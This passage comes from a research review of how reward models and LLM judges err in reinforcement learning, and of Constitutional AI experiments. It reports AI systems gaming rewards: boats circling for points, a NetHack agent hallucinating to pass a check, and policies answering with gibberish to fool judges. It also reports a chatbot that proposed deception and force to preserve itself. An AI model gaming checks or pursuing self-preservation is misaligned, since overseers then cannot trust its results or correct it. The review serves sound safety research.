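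Real training runs end before the slower learner catches up. Gupta and Joshi report that in the Python experiment with J = 0.3, accuracy ended at 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. In another study they cover, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J only 0.2. A Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the flips. But a Llama model collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%, which makes J 0.4, where the equation predicts slow progress at worst.

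### A trick that always works

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is good, so every bad answer has the same chance a of being accepted. Real judges' errors also depend on what the answer contains. For example, a judge may catch nearly every false promise of a new kettle but accept those that come with a convincing dispatch record. Since the policy writes the answers, it can learn to include such a record and get false promises accepted.

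Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic if it depends on a feature of the reply. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

Suppose a policy answers either with an honest attempt or with a worthless trick. Honest attempts are good 60% of the time, and the judge marks them correctly. The judge always accepts the trick, which makes up 1% of answers at the start. Each training step multiplies each type's share of answers by exp(0.1 × its average reward), then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

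Honest attempts earn 0.6 on average and the trick earns 1, so each step multiplies the ratio of tricks to honest attempts by exp(0.1 × 0.4), an increase of about 4%. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 1 to 1 when exp(0.04t) = 99, so the trick makes up half of all answers after about 115 steps.

| Step | Share of tricks | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.604 | 0.594 |
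| 50 | 7% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 115 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 97% | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Before training, this judge is right about 99% of answers. Its false positive rate is about 2.5% and it makes no false negatives, so 1 − a − b is 0.975 and the earlier result predicts that learning will be almost undisturbed. But true quality falls to almost nothing, even though 1 − a − b stays above zero for the whole run. The false positive rate is an average over all bad answers, so it does not show that the judge always rejects one kind of bad answer and always accepts another.

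The outcome also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. The trick would take about 920 steps to reach half of all answers if honest attempts succeeded 95% of the time, but 57 if they succeeded 20% of the time. The example also assumes that the policy can choose to make an honest attempt but can't make it succeed. If training could reinforce the successful attempts directly, they would receive a reward of 1, as the trick does, and the trick would level off at about one answer in 60. Exploitable errors are therefore most dangerous on tasks where the policy is failing and can't improve quickly.

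### Why the scores don't show it

The proxy reward in the table rises smoothly, much as it would in a successful run. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens in general, for a judge that never changes and accepts every good answer. Let p be the share of answers the judge accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is p(1 − q), and it falls whenever

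p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

Suppose the judge at first accepts 60 answers out of 100, of which 6 are wrong. Later it accepts 80, of which 30 are wrong. The reward has gone up by a third, but the number of accepted answers that are correct has dropped from 54 to 50.

Whether correctness improves depends heavily on the share of accepted answers that are wrong at the start. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness improved throughout when that share was 10%, improved and then declined when it was 30%, and declined from the beginning when it was 50%. They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to a rule, using a checker that checked only the last two digits. The prompt included a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

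They also prove that nobody can detect the problem from the training record alone, however complete it is. The proof compares two worlds with the same judge and the same policy. In one, every answer the judge accepts is right, and in the other, some are wrong. The judge gives the same verdicts in both, so the replies, scores and updates are equally likely in both, and any alarm that depends only on those records must go off equally often. The proof doesn't cover checks that use information about correctness beyond the judge's verdicts, such as a person checking the kettle shop's stock or a reference judge that has more information than the training judge.

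### Picking the best of many answers

Developers can also optimise against a judge without training, by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the judge adds an independent, normally distributed error with variance 0.25, so the score has variance 1.25. If an answer's score is above average by some amount, its expected quality is above average by 1/1.25, or 80%, of that amount.

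The 80% holds at every level. The top-scoring of 16 answers scores about 1.97 above average, of which 1.58 is real. The top-scoring of 1,000 scores 3.62 above average, of which 2.90 is real. A perfect judge would find answers 1.77 and 3.24 above average. The imperfect judge therefore loses about a tenth of the possible gain, but choosing from more answers always helps.

This depends on very large errors being extremely rare. For example, a judge might have a glitch that gives one answer in 10,000 a score of 1,000 regardless of its quality. If you choose the highest-scoring of 16 answers, the glitch determines the winner about once in 625 selections. If you choose from 100,000, it nearly always does, and the winner is no better than a random answer.

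Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) formalise this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* with two theorems about answers that score above a threshold. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Both theorems assume that the error is independent of quality.

- If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a finite average and a sufficiently thinner tail, then raising the threshold eventually brings expected quality back down to the average of all answers. The real share of the score vanishes.
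- If the tail of the error is thinner than any exponential, as it is for a normal distribution, and quality has a finite average and no upper limit, then expected quality grows without limit as the threshold rises.

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in x. The first theorem assumes a slightly stronger condition.

Heavy tails can also defeat the penalty that many developers add to keep a policy close to its starting model. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. It behaves normally almost all the time but very occasionally produces an answer with an enormous score. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a policy.

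Independence is the harder condition to defend. When researchers track true quality with a second judge, they sometimes see it rise and then fall as optimisation continues, which independent normal errors can't produce. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In their example, the judge scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large errors on middling ones. Although its errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores come almost entirely from middling answers, so selecting more strongly for high scores doesn't lead to excellent answers.

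A judge that rates from 1 to 10 can't make an error of 1,000, and Kwa and colleagues note that limiting the reward's range prevents the catastrophic case. The two open reward models they tested also looked light-tailed. But the trick in the worked example needed no score above 1. The trick does far less damage under selection than in training. If you sample many answers from the starting policy and keep any one that the judge accepts, that answer is good about 98% of the time. Selection keeps the honest attempts that succeeded, whereas training in that example can only change how often the policy makes an honest attempt.

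### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of even one pair of policies. Rewarding their cleaning robot only for the attic and the bedroom caused no reversal, because the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. A reversal appears once the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. One policy cleans the attic half the time and nothing else, which earns a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.5 each. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, which earns a lower proxy reward of 0.4 but a higher true reward of 1.4.

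Their first theorem generalises this to any environment with finitely many states and actions. If the available policies include some randomised policy and every small variation on it, an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The same holds if we consider only policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that act almost without randomness, because both sets still contain such a policy and all its small variations.

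The result is more hopeful for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that tells some policies apart without ranking them all exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition. If each policy is plotted as a point according to how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on a single line. On a line, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all equal, so no such proxy exists. Further conditions are needed to guarantee a simplification, which is a proxy that differs from the true reward only by treating some unequal policies as equal, if it must still tell some policies apart.

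Language models sample their words from a probability distribution, so the strict theorem is the relevant one for a judge. Almost any judge that makes mistakes is hackable in this sense, but the definition does not depend on how large the reversal is or whether training would ever reach it. Skalse and colleagues say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, get a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. A person values several attributes of the world, and the proxy rewards only some of them. They prove that optimising the proxy for long enough makes the person worse off than any level you care to name, under two conditions:

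1. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This is typically true when improving one attribute costs more and more of the others.
2. At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough to do that much harm.

Their example is a website that ranks posts and is meant to provide advertising revenue, high-quality engagement, varied content and community well-being. Whichever two of the four it rewards, the total value eventually falls below zero. They also prove that the website can avoid this if its system holds the unrewarded attributes fixed, or if the system doesn't waste resources and people keep revising the proxy faster than the system changes the world.

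The worked example proves that a judge with a low error rate on the starting answers can still lead to a large loss. The usual measure of loss is regret, the gap in true quality between the best available policy and the one that training produces. Honest attempts alone would give a true quality of 0.6, but the trained policy ends up near zero. Making the trick rarer lowers the judge's error rate as far as you like. Training then takes longer to converge on the trick, but the policy that maximises the score still uses only the trick.

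Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove a partial converse for a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. If only answers that are rare enough at the start of training get wrong scores, then training for a fixed time ends close to where training on the true reward would have ended. The highest starting probability these answers can have shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the condition soon becomes very hard to meet.

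Some errors even help. Suppose a policy often writes mediocre answers and seldom excellent ones. If the judge scores the mediocre answers accurately, the policy can stay stuck near them for a very long time, because they are common and better than average. Shang and colleagues prove that scoring them too low can speed up progress towards the excellent ones. How often a reward model ranks answers correctly is therefore a crude predictor of training results. In the paper's experiments, measures that weight errors by their likely harm usually did better, though some correlations were still weak.

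### What the theorems leave out for a real judge

Most of these results apply to hand-written rewards as well as to judges, because the proofs use only the numbers that the proxy assigns. Skalse's theorem therefore covers both the courtesy counter and the most capable language model. The formula with 1 − a − b works for any pass-or-fail check, including software tests.

The theorem about missing attributes is a partial exception. It closely fits a hand-written formula or a short rubric, because anything unlisted has no effect on the score. A judge that rates replies as a whole may mark one down for rudeness or waste even if nobody listed them, in which case those attributes aren't missing. But anything absent from the judge's input, such as the shop's stock, is still missing, however good its judgement is. The results on heavy tails concern rewards without a fixed range, so they apply better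 to some reward models and game scores than to a rating out of 10.

None of the theorems gives a particular judge's error rate or predicts which of its errors a particular policy will find. Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a theory for exploitable errors the largest gap in the field. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) proposes that, before training, developers multiply how often the starting policy produces each known trick by how often the judge accepts it. The product, called exposure, is the rate at which the trick earns rewards at the start of training.

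They tested the rule on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning mathematics, with seven different judges. The original model produced only 19 tricks in about 175,000 answers, so they first trained it to produce 14 kinds of trick at various low rates. The policy exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one it exploited always had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that first trick in 6 of the 12 runs, and how often the policy produced each trick predicted it in 2.

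All 12 runs used hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On such problems, a trick that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so training reinforces it more strongly. This agrees with the worked example, where the trick becomes dominant sooner when honest attempts fail more often.

The timing agrees less well. In the worked example, a trick that starts ten times rarer needs only about 58 more steps. Lyu and colleagues found that the time before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a trick with a tenth of the exposure would take about ten times as long. Rad and colleagues' equation implies the same pattern if applied to tricks, because a rare type of answer grows at a rate proportional to the square of its share. Very rare tricks may therefore be safer in practice than the worked example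 suggests, at least in short runs.

Exposure predicts only which trick comes first. In several runs, a second trick that the judge accepted more often later overtook the first. *SimHack* (2026) also found that when detectable hacking begins depends on the training recipe and chance, as well as on the policy's initial tendency to hack. A simulator that accounts for the recipe predicted when it would begin with a median error of 11.3%.

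## Experiments that compare judges with hand-written rewards

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there to hit them, while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Google DeepMind later included the case in a public list of what it calls specification gaming, where a system meets the literal objective but not the designer's purpose. In another entry, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

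Even experts often write flawed rewards, so an imperfect judge can still do better. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey by Serena Booth and colleagues in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the rewards they end up with are suboptimal. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues checked published rewards for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Trial and error also tends to fit the reward to one learning algorithm, so it may work badly with another.

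### Negotiators with a described style

Kwon and colleagues made one of the first direct comparisons, with GPT-3 as the judge. In their longest task, an agent named Alice bargains with a partner named Bob over books, hats and balls. The researchers wanted Alice to negotiate in a particular style, and defined each style precisely enough for code to check. For example, a versatile Alice never repeats a proposal, and a competitive Alice ends up with more points than Bob. The judge's prompt omitted these definitions and instead contained three sample negotiations, each with a yes or no and a short explanation.

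They compared this judge with two other rewards, a small model trained on the same three examples and the hand-written definition. Agents trained with GPT-3 showed the right style 46% more accurately on average than agents trained with the small model, and came within 4% of those trained on the definition. The small model would have needed hundreds more labelled examples to match GPT-3's labels.

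For the versatile style, the small model labelled negotiations about as accurately as GPT-3 did, but only because it answered "no" for 96% of them and about 70% weren't versatile. An agent learns little from a reward that is almost always zero, and the agent trained on these labels was much less versatile. The hand-written definition of "competitive" also had a weakness, since agents trained on it more often failed to reach any deal, which left both sides with nothing.

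This test favours hand-written rewards, because the researchers chose styles they could define in a sentence. In a pilot without such definitions, ten people each picked a style, such as "polite" or "considerate", and explained three examples of it. They rated the resulting agent 3.72 out of 5 for matching their style, compared with 1.56 for an agent trained on the same examples with every yes and no swapped. GPT-3 had evidently picked up some of what they meant. But an agent trained to do the opposite is easy to beat, and the pilot didn't include a hand-written reward.

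GPT-3 could also apply some well-known ideas of fairness without examples. The researchers used its verdicts to train agents in two-player games with four possible outcomes. The agents always learned to choose an outcome with equal payoffs when that was the objective, and they succeeded 75% of the time when the objective was to maximize the worse-off player's payoff. When the researchers scrambled which payoffs went with which choices, GPT-3's labels became less accurate for most objectives. They suspected that GPT-3 had seen the standard versions in its training data.

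### A dungeon game and a hallucinated goal

*NetHack* is a difficult computer game in which the player explores a dungeon that is different every time. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) gave the language model Llama 2 pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens.", and asked which was better for the player. They then fitted a reward model to its choices. An agent trained only on that reward model got a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself. An agent trained on both did better still.

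The game's score rises when the player reaches a new level or picks up gold there, so the agent trained on it hurried down to levels where the monsters were too dangerous for it. The language model ranked messages higher when they described events that tend to help later, such as opening a door. The agent trained on these rankings killed more monsters and lived longer. The score measured success reasonably well but gave the agent little guidance on how to achieve it.

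The difference was larger when the hand-written reward came only at the end. In two tasks, the agent received 50 points for reaching the third or fourth level. Agents trained on those points alone never succeeded, while agents trained on the language model's preferences made good progress.

The language model had help with this from the researchers, who wrote code that ignored low scores and reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in the same game. Their usual prompt also mentioned gold, monsters and stairs, although the method still worked fairly well without those hints.

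In the hardest task, the agent had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives more than five levels down. A hand-written check gave it 50 points when the Oracle appeared to be nearby. The agent trained on both rewards passed this check about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. It had learned to survive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, then kill the mold and eat its corpse, which makes the player hallucinate and see monsters as other characters. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle, and the check counted the task as complete.

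The hand-written check was faulty, but the agent trained on that check alone never found the trick. Finding it required survival skills that the agent learned from the language model's reward. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward led to acceptable behaviour by itself. When they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning much, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. A developer who had tried only the reworded prompt would have had no sign that the check was broken.

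### Rewards from images

Some researchers use models that take images to judge a robot's behaviour, since it doesn't come with text messages. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes training a simulated humanoid robot to take poses described in a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward came from CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers, which are similar when the sentence fits the image. The more similar the lists for the camera image and the sentence, the higher the reward. The robot learned several poses, including kneeling and the side splits. Writing a reward by hand would mean working out where every limb should be. The researchers had no formula for a correct pose, so they checked videos of the robot against short written criteria.

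CLIP measures resemblance and doesn't reason about whether the robot has done the task, which makes it a weaker judge than a model that explains its verdict. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how this weakness affects agents on longer tasks. They trained agents in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a navigation task called Minigrid, and Crafter, a survival game similar to *Minecraft*. In all three, the agent receives a hand-written reward only when it reaches a goal. The researchers added a reward for how closely the agent's behaviour matched the current instruction in an expert's walkthrough.

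| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Goal and novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Goal and image similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Goal, novelty and image similarity | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Goal, novelty and repaired image similarity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

"Novelty" is a language-free bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In all three environments, agents did worse with the image reward than with the goal reward alone. A second version of the image reward, which compared longer stretches of behaviour, had the same problem.

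The cause was mostly false positives. The similarity model gave high scores to behaviour that completed only half of an instruction, did the steps in the wrong order, or did something the instruction prohibited. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent first has to fetch a key, it received rewards even for falling off cliffs. To compare false positives with missed rewards, Huang and colleagues replaced the model with a perfect one and deliberately added errors. In one version it failed to reward some of the correct places, and in the other it gave a small reward, once each, at some wrong places. The false positives did more damage, because they lead the agent somewhere it shouldn't go, while a missed reward leaves it about as well off as it would have been without the extra help. They accept that long tasks with few true rewards may exaggerate the difference.

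Their fix gives a reward only once per instruction, and only when the similarity is very high. It also gives smaller rewards for instructions that the model has recently marked as fulfilled too often. Together with the novelty bonus, this produced the best result in *Montezuma's Revenge* and a slight improvement in Minigrid. In Crafter, the agent still did better without any image reward.

### Checkers reject and judges accept

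A hand-written checker for mathematics problems can extract the final answer from a model's reply and compare it with an answer key. Two measures of how well it does this are precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that it accepts.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on answers from a strong open model. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. On four sets of mathematics problems, the checkers' precision was at least 0.99 and their recall was between 0.78 and 0.95. On general science questions, precision was at least 0.98, but recall was only 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58, meaning that the checkers rejected between 42% and 65% of the correct answers.

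In one example, the answer key has π/4 and the model answers 45°, which is the same angle. A programmer can add a rule for degrees, but that rule won't cover a question where the key has "3 hours" and a model answers "180 minutes". Recall was also lower for stronger models, partly because they solve harder problems whose answers can take more forms.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by another checker were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was. When they read 200 of these answers, they found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the key. A checker's settings also affect how many correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 audit by E. Xin, in which four configurations of common checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2%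 of answers that were mathematically identical to the key.

Judges tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Cai and colleagues in which a checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers to a set of mathematics problems and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. One minus the sum of the two error rates is about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. Both values are positive, so if the errors were random, either one would still train the policy in the right direction.

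Hand-written checkers and language models can both accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. A checker that matches answers against a key rejects any answer its programmer didn't foresee, but code accepts too much when it tests only part of what people want, as the check for "exactly five numbers" did. Software tests often have this problem, because a program can pass a few tests and still be wrong. When researchers gave one set of programming problems 80 times as many tests, measured success rates dropped by as much as 28.9%. A language model can accept a wrong answer because it sounds plausible, but one reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

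### What these errors do in training

Rejecting correct answers wastes training data. Early in training, the checker that Xu and colleagues used found no correct answer for half of the questions. According to the language models, the true figure was 35%. The policy learns nothing from a question when every answer to it scores zero. This does the most harm on hard questions, where a rare correct answer would have been most informative.

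The usual remedy is to let a judge review the answers that the checker rejects. The judge can then accept correct answers that the checker missed, but it can also accept wrong ones. It can't overturn anything the checker has accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that the average test score rose from 51.82 to 54.46 when Xu and colleagues added a small judge of about 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody has reported how many wrong answers that judge accepts.

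Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared several judges in the same role, using a 7-billion-parameter policy. The mathematics columns in the table show average scores over six tests at the best point of each run. The science column shows scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions.

| Reward | Mathematics, first training set | Mathematics, second training set | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
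| Before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Checker alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Checker and an existing specialised judge | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Checker and the researchers' own fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The existing judge, called general-verifier, helped most on science, where the checker missed correct answers most often. In the last row, the policy exploited the judge. The researchers had fine-tuned this judge to compare answers, which raised its average precision on fixed answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. In the first mathematics run, the reward from this judge rose sharply after about 450 steps, while the policy's scores from GPT-4o, the reference judge, fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The score of 55.6 comes from before this collapse. On science, the reward and GPT-4o's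 assessment diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy did slightly worse than it had before training.

In the first mathematics run, the same judge without the fine-tuning gave the best average, 57.3, with no sign of exploitation. But it was not much harder to fool: in a separate test, it accepted empty symbols as correct 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% after fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that their policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness, which would fit Lyu and colleagues' results on exposure. A run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to use with a different policy.

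A third kind of judge gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. With one such judge, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout. Huang, Zeng and colleagues think this is partly because a misleading answer has more chances to steer a judge that reasons in writing. All of these judges were small, with 3 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't settle how well a leading model of 2026 would judge.

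Policies also exploit checkers, sometimes harmlessly, as when some learned to put their final answer in the box that the checker looks for. Gupta and Joshi describe a more serious case, in which models had to work out a logical rule from examples but the checker tested only whether their predictions were right. After training, one model listed the predictions one by one, without finding a rule, on up to 74% of the hard problems.

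### Reward code written by a model

Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots, in a system called Eureka:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy on each candidate and scores the policy with a measure of success that people wrote.
3. GPT-4 receives the best candidate and a summary of how each part of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 more.

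The researchers ran the five-round search five times for each task and compared the results with rewards written by the experts who had designed the tasks. Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a scale set by the experts' results. The training settings favored the experts because they had been chosen to suit the experts' rewards, but Eureka had the advantage of trying up to 400 candidates per task. Its rewards were worse than the experts' at first and overtook them only after several rounds.

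Eureka did better still when it started from the experts' code, on a set of tasks the researchers chose for this test. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter, such as the distance between a hand and an object, but are less good at combining them into a reward. GPT-4's combinations often had little in common with the experts', especially on hard tasks.

GPT-4 wrote the rewards, but the researchers used a hand-written measure to choose among them, so the search could only be as good as that measure. When they taught a simulated humanoid to run, they also tried replacing the measure's feedback with written comments from a person. The humanoid then ran more slowly but more steadily, and most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred this, which shows that the original measure had left out something people cared about.

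Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, removed the hand-written measure. In their system, a language model uses only a description in words to write both the reward functions and the measures for ranking them. The system's best results matched or beat Eureka's, but the average candidate failed, so it had to run several times and select the best. The ranking is therefore very important, and if the model overlooks safety when it writes the measures, nothing in the ranking will favor a safe reward function.

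### Which reward suits which task

A hand-written check is hard to beat for answers in a known format. If it rejects many correct answers, developers can have a judge review the rejected ones, as long as they also watch for wrong answers that the judge accepts. The experiments support this most clearly in general science, where the checkers rejected many correct answers and a good judge recovered some of them.

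In *NetHack*, by contrast, code could measure the result but gave little guidance along the way, and a language model's preferences supplied that guidance. The image rewards were also meant to provide such guidance but mostly did harm, so a judge has to be fairly accurate before its guidance is better than none. Keeping the hand-written score as a separate measurement can reveal when the guidance has gone wrong. The Oracle task shows why it is also important to look at what the agent actually does.

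Reward code written by a model is a good compromise when the important quantities are already available as numbers, as in a robot simulator. Gibberish can't raise the reward that such code computes. For the kettle shop, a model could write code that checks a promised delivery against the stock list, but it would struggle, as a person would, to write code that checks whether the apology sounds sincere.

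These comparisons offer the least evidence about tasks that nobody can reduce to code, which are the main reason for using judges. Researchers need a measure of success to compare two rewards, so they mostly choose tasks where code can provide one. For the other tasks, the nearest evidence comes from Kwon and colleagues' ten volunteers, the videos of robot poses and the 20 people who preferred the steadier runner.

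## Experiments that train language models on broad written principles

Since 2022, researchers at Anthropic have trained chatbots to pursue aims that code cannot check, such as being harmless or doing what is best for humanity. A language model receives a written principle and two replies, and picks the reply that fits the principle better. The researchers had no formula for evaluating the finished chatbots either, so they asked people which one they preferred, had other models score the replies, and asked the chatbots about themselves.

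### From a principle to a policy

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a chatbot that people had trained only to be helpful, so it would also help with harmful requests. They wanted to make it harmless without having people label harmful replies, so they wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution.

In the first stage of training, the chatbot corrects itself:

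1. The chatbot receives a harmful request, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and complies.
2. A prompt asks it to point out what was harmful in its reply.
3. Another prompt asks it to rewrite the reply. The new version explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy.
4. Steps 2 and 3 run four times, each time with a principle drawn at random.
5. The researchers train a fresh model to imitate the rewritten replies, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

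The criticisms in step 2 were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten replies were usually less harmful anyway.

The second stage uses a judge:

1. The model from the first stage writes two replies to a harmful request.
2. The judge receives the conversation, both replies and a randomly drawn principle. One principle asks which reply "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
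3. The judge's probability for each reply becomes the label. If it gives reply A 70%, the label is 0.7 and not a plain win.
4. The researchers fit a reward model to 182,831 of these labels, together with 135,296 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful reply.
5. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score well with the reward model.

People therefore still decided what counted as helpful. The principles replaced human labels only for harmlessness.

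When the judge reasoned in writing before it answered, it was almost certain of its choice in nearly every case. Under the usual formula for reward models, a label of 99% corresponds to a difference of 4.6 points between the two replies' scores. Bai and colleagues limited these labels to between 40% and 60%, which corresponds to a difference of at most 0.4 points. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme replies.

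Crowd workers then talked to pairs of chatbots and chose the better reply at each turn. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the chatbot trained on principles less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison slightly favored the chatbot trained on principles, because the people who supplied the human labels had tended to reward evasive answers such as "I can't answer that", while the crowd workers were told to prefer a reply that explained its objection when both replies were equally harmless. But this also shows an advantage of written principles, because a developer who changes their mind about evasiveness can edit a sentence and have the judge relabel the data.

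Too much training made the chatbot harsh, or led it to add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. A formula that scores answers by counting polite phrases fails in much the same way. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although the researchers judged this by reading samples themselves.

They also varied how many principles the chatbot used to correct itself, and found no clear effect on how harmless the rewritten replies were. That raised the possibility that one broad principle might be enough.

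### One broad principle against twenty specific ones

A chatbot trained only to be helpful can pick up habits that nobody asked for. When researchers at Anthropic asked one how it would protect something essential to its survival, it suggested secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, looked at five such traits:

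- a stated desire for power
- a stated desire for self-preservation
- a stated desire to copy itself
- a tendency to seek risks
- a stated desire for, or insistence on, an identity of its own

The word "stated" is there because they measured what the models wrote, without claiming that the models wanted anything.

They trained three reward models of 175 billion parameters each:

| Reward model | Principles for the judge | Questions |
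|---|---|---|
| Specific | Four for each trait, such as preferring the reply with less desire for power | About 99,000 on the five traits |
| Broad, same questions | Nine on the good of humanity | The same questions and replies |
| Broad, wider questions | The same nine | 97,706 on a wider range of traits |

The first two differ only in the principles, so any difference in their results comes from the wording.

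Kundu and colleagues summarise the broad principle as "do what's best for humanity", but the judge received one of nine versions, such as a question about which reply was less of a threat to humanity. Three of the nine concern the AI's own interests, goals or desires, which are close to the subject of the traits. A language model also wrote the wider questions by extending the original five traits. The principles in the experiment were therefore closer to the behaviour being tested than the summary implies.

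The researchers tested the reward models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions each. A typical question asks whether the chatbot would say that it ought to shape politics and the economy to serve its own goals. "No" is the harmless answer, and a reward model gets the question right if it scores "No" above "Yes". On most sets, guessing would be right half the time.

On some traits, the broad reward models did nearly as well as the specific one. They did worst on identity, where they were right a little under 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest this trait is only weakly connected to the good of humanity. That seems plausible, since someone who loves humanity could still think an AI has an identity.

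The broad principle did surprisingly well on ordinary harm. The test used 500 pairs of replies where four crowd workers had agreed which reply was less harmful. The reward model with the wider questions beat one trained on human labels of harm, even though its own training data did not target ordinary harm.

The researchers trained reward models with 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters, and the broad principle worked well only at the largest size. The specific principles also worked much better at 175 billion than at 52 billion, though at 52 billion they already gave reasonable results on risk-seeking and the desire for power. The judge had 175 billion parameters in every case, so the smaller reward models had equally good labels but failed to learn the distinction from them. Because the researchers tested only one size above 52 billion, the experiment can't locate a threshold, and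 these 2023 results are weak evidence of what newer models of the same size can learn.

Reward models also did better when trained on replies from a 6.4-billion-parameter chatbot than on replies from a 175-billion-parameter one. Kundu and colleagues suspect that two replies from the smaller chatbot were more likely to differ in meaning. When two replies mean the same thing, the judge can choose between them only by style, and the reward model learns to favor style.

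### A chatbot that stopped answering

For the last step, Kundu and colleagues trained three policies from the same helpful chatbot. The first used a reward model based only on the broad principle. The second added an equal number of human comparisons for helpfulness. The third followed the standard 2022 method, using those helpfulness comparisons and principles about harm.

Crowd workers found the policy trained with the broad principle and helpfulness data as helpful as the standard policy and nearly as harmless. When asked the question about survival, it wrote that it would take no deceptive or harmful action just to survive, whereas the standard policy still suggested hiding the essential thing and building up power to deter others.

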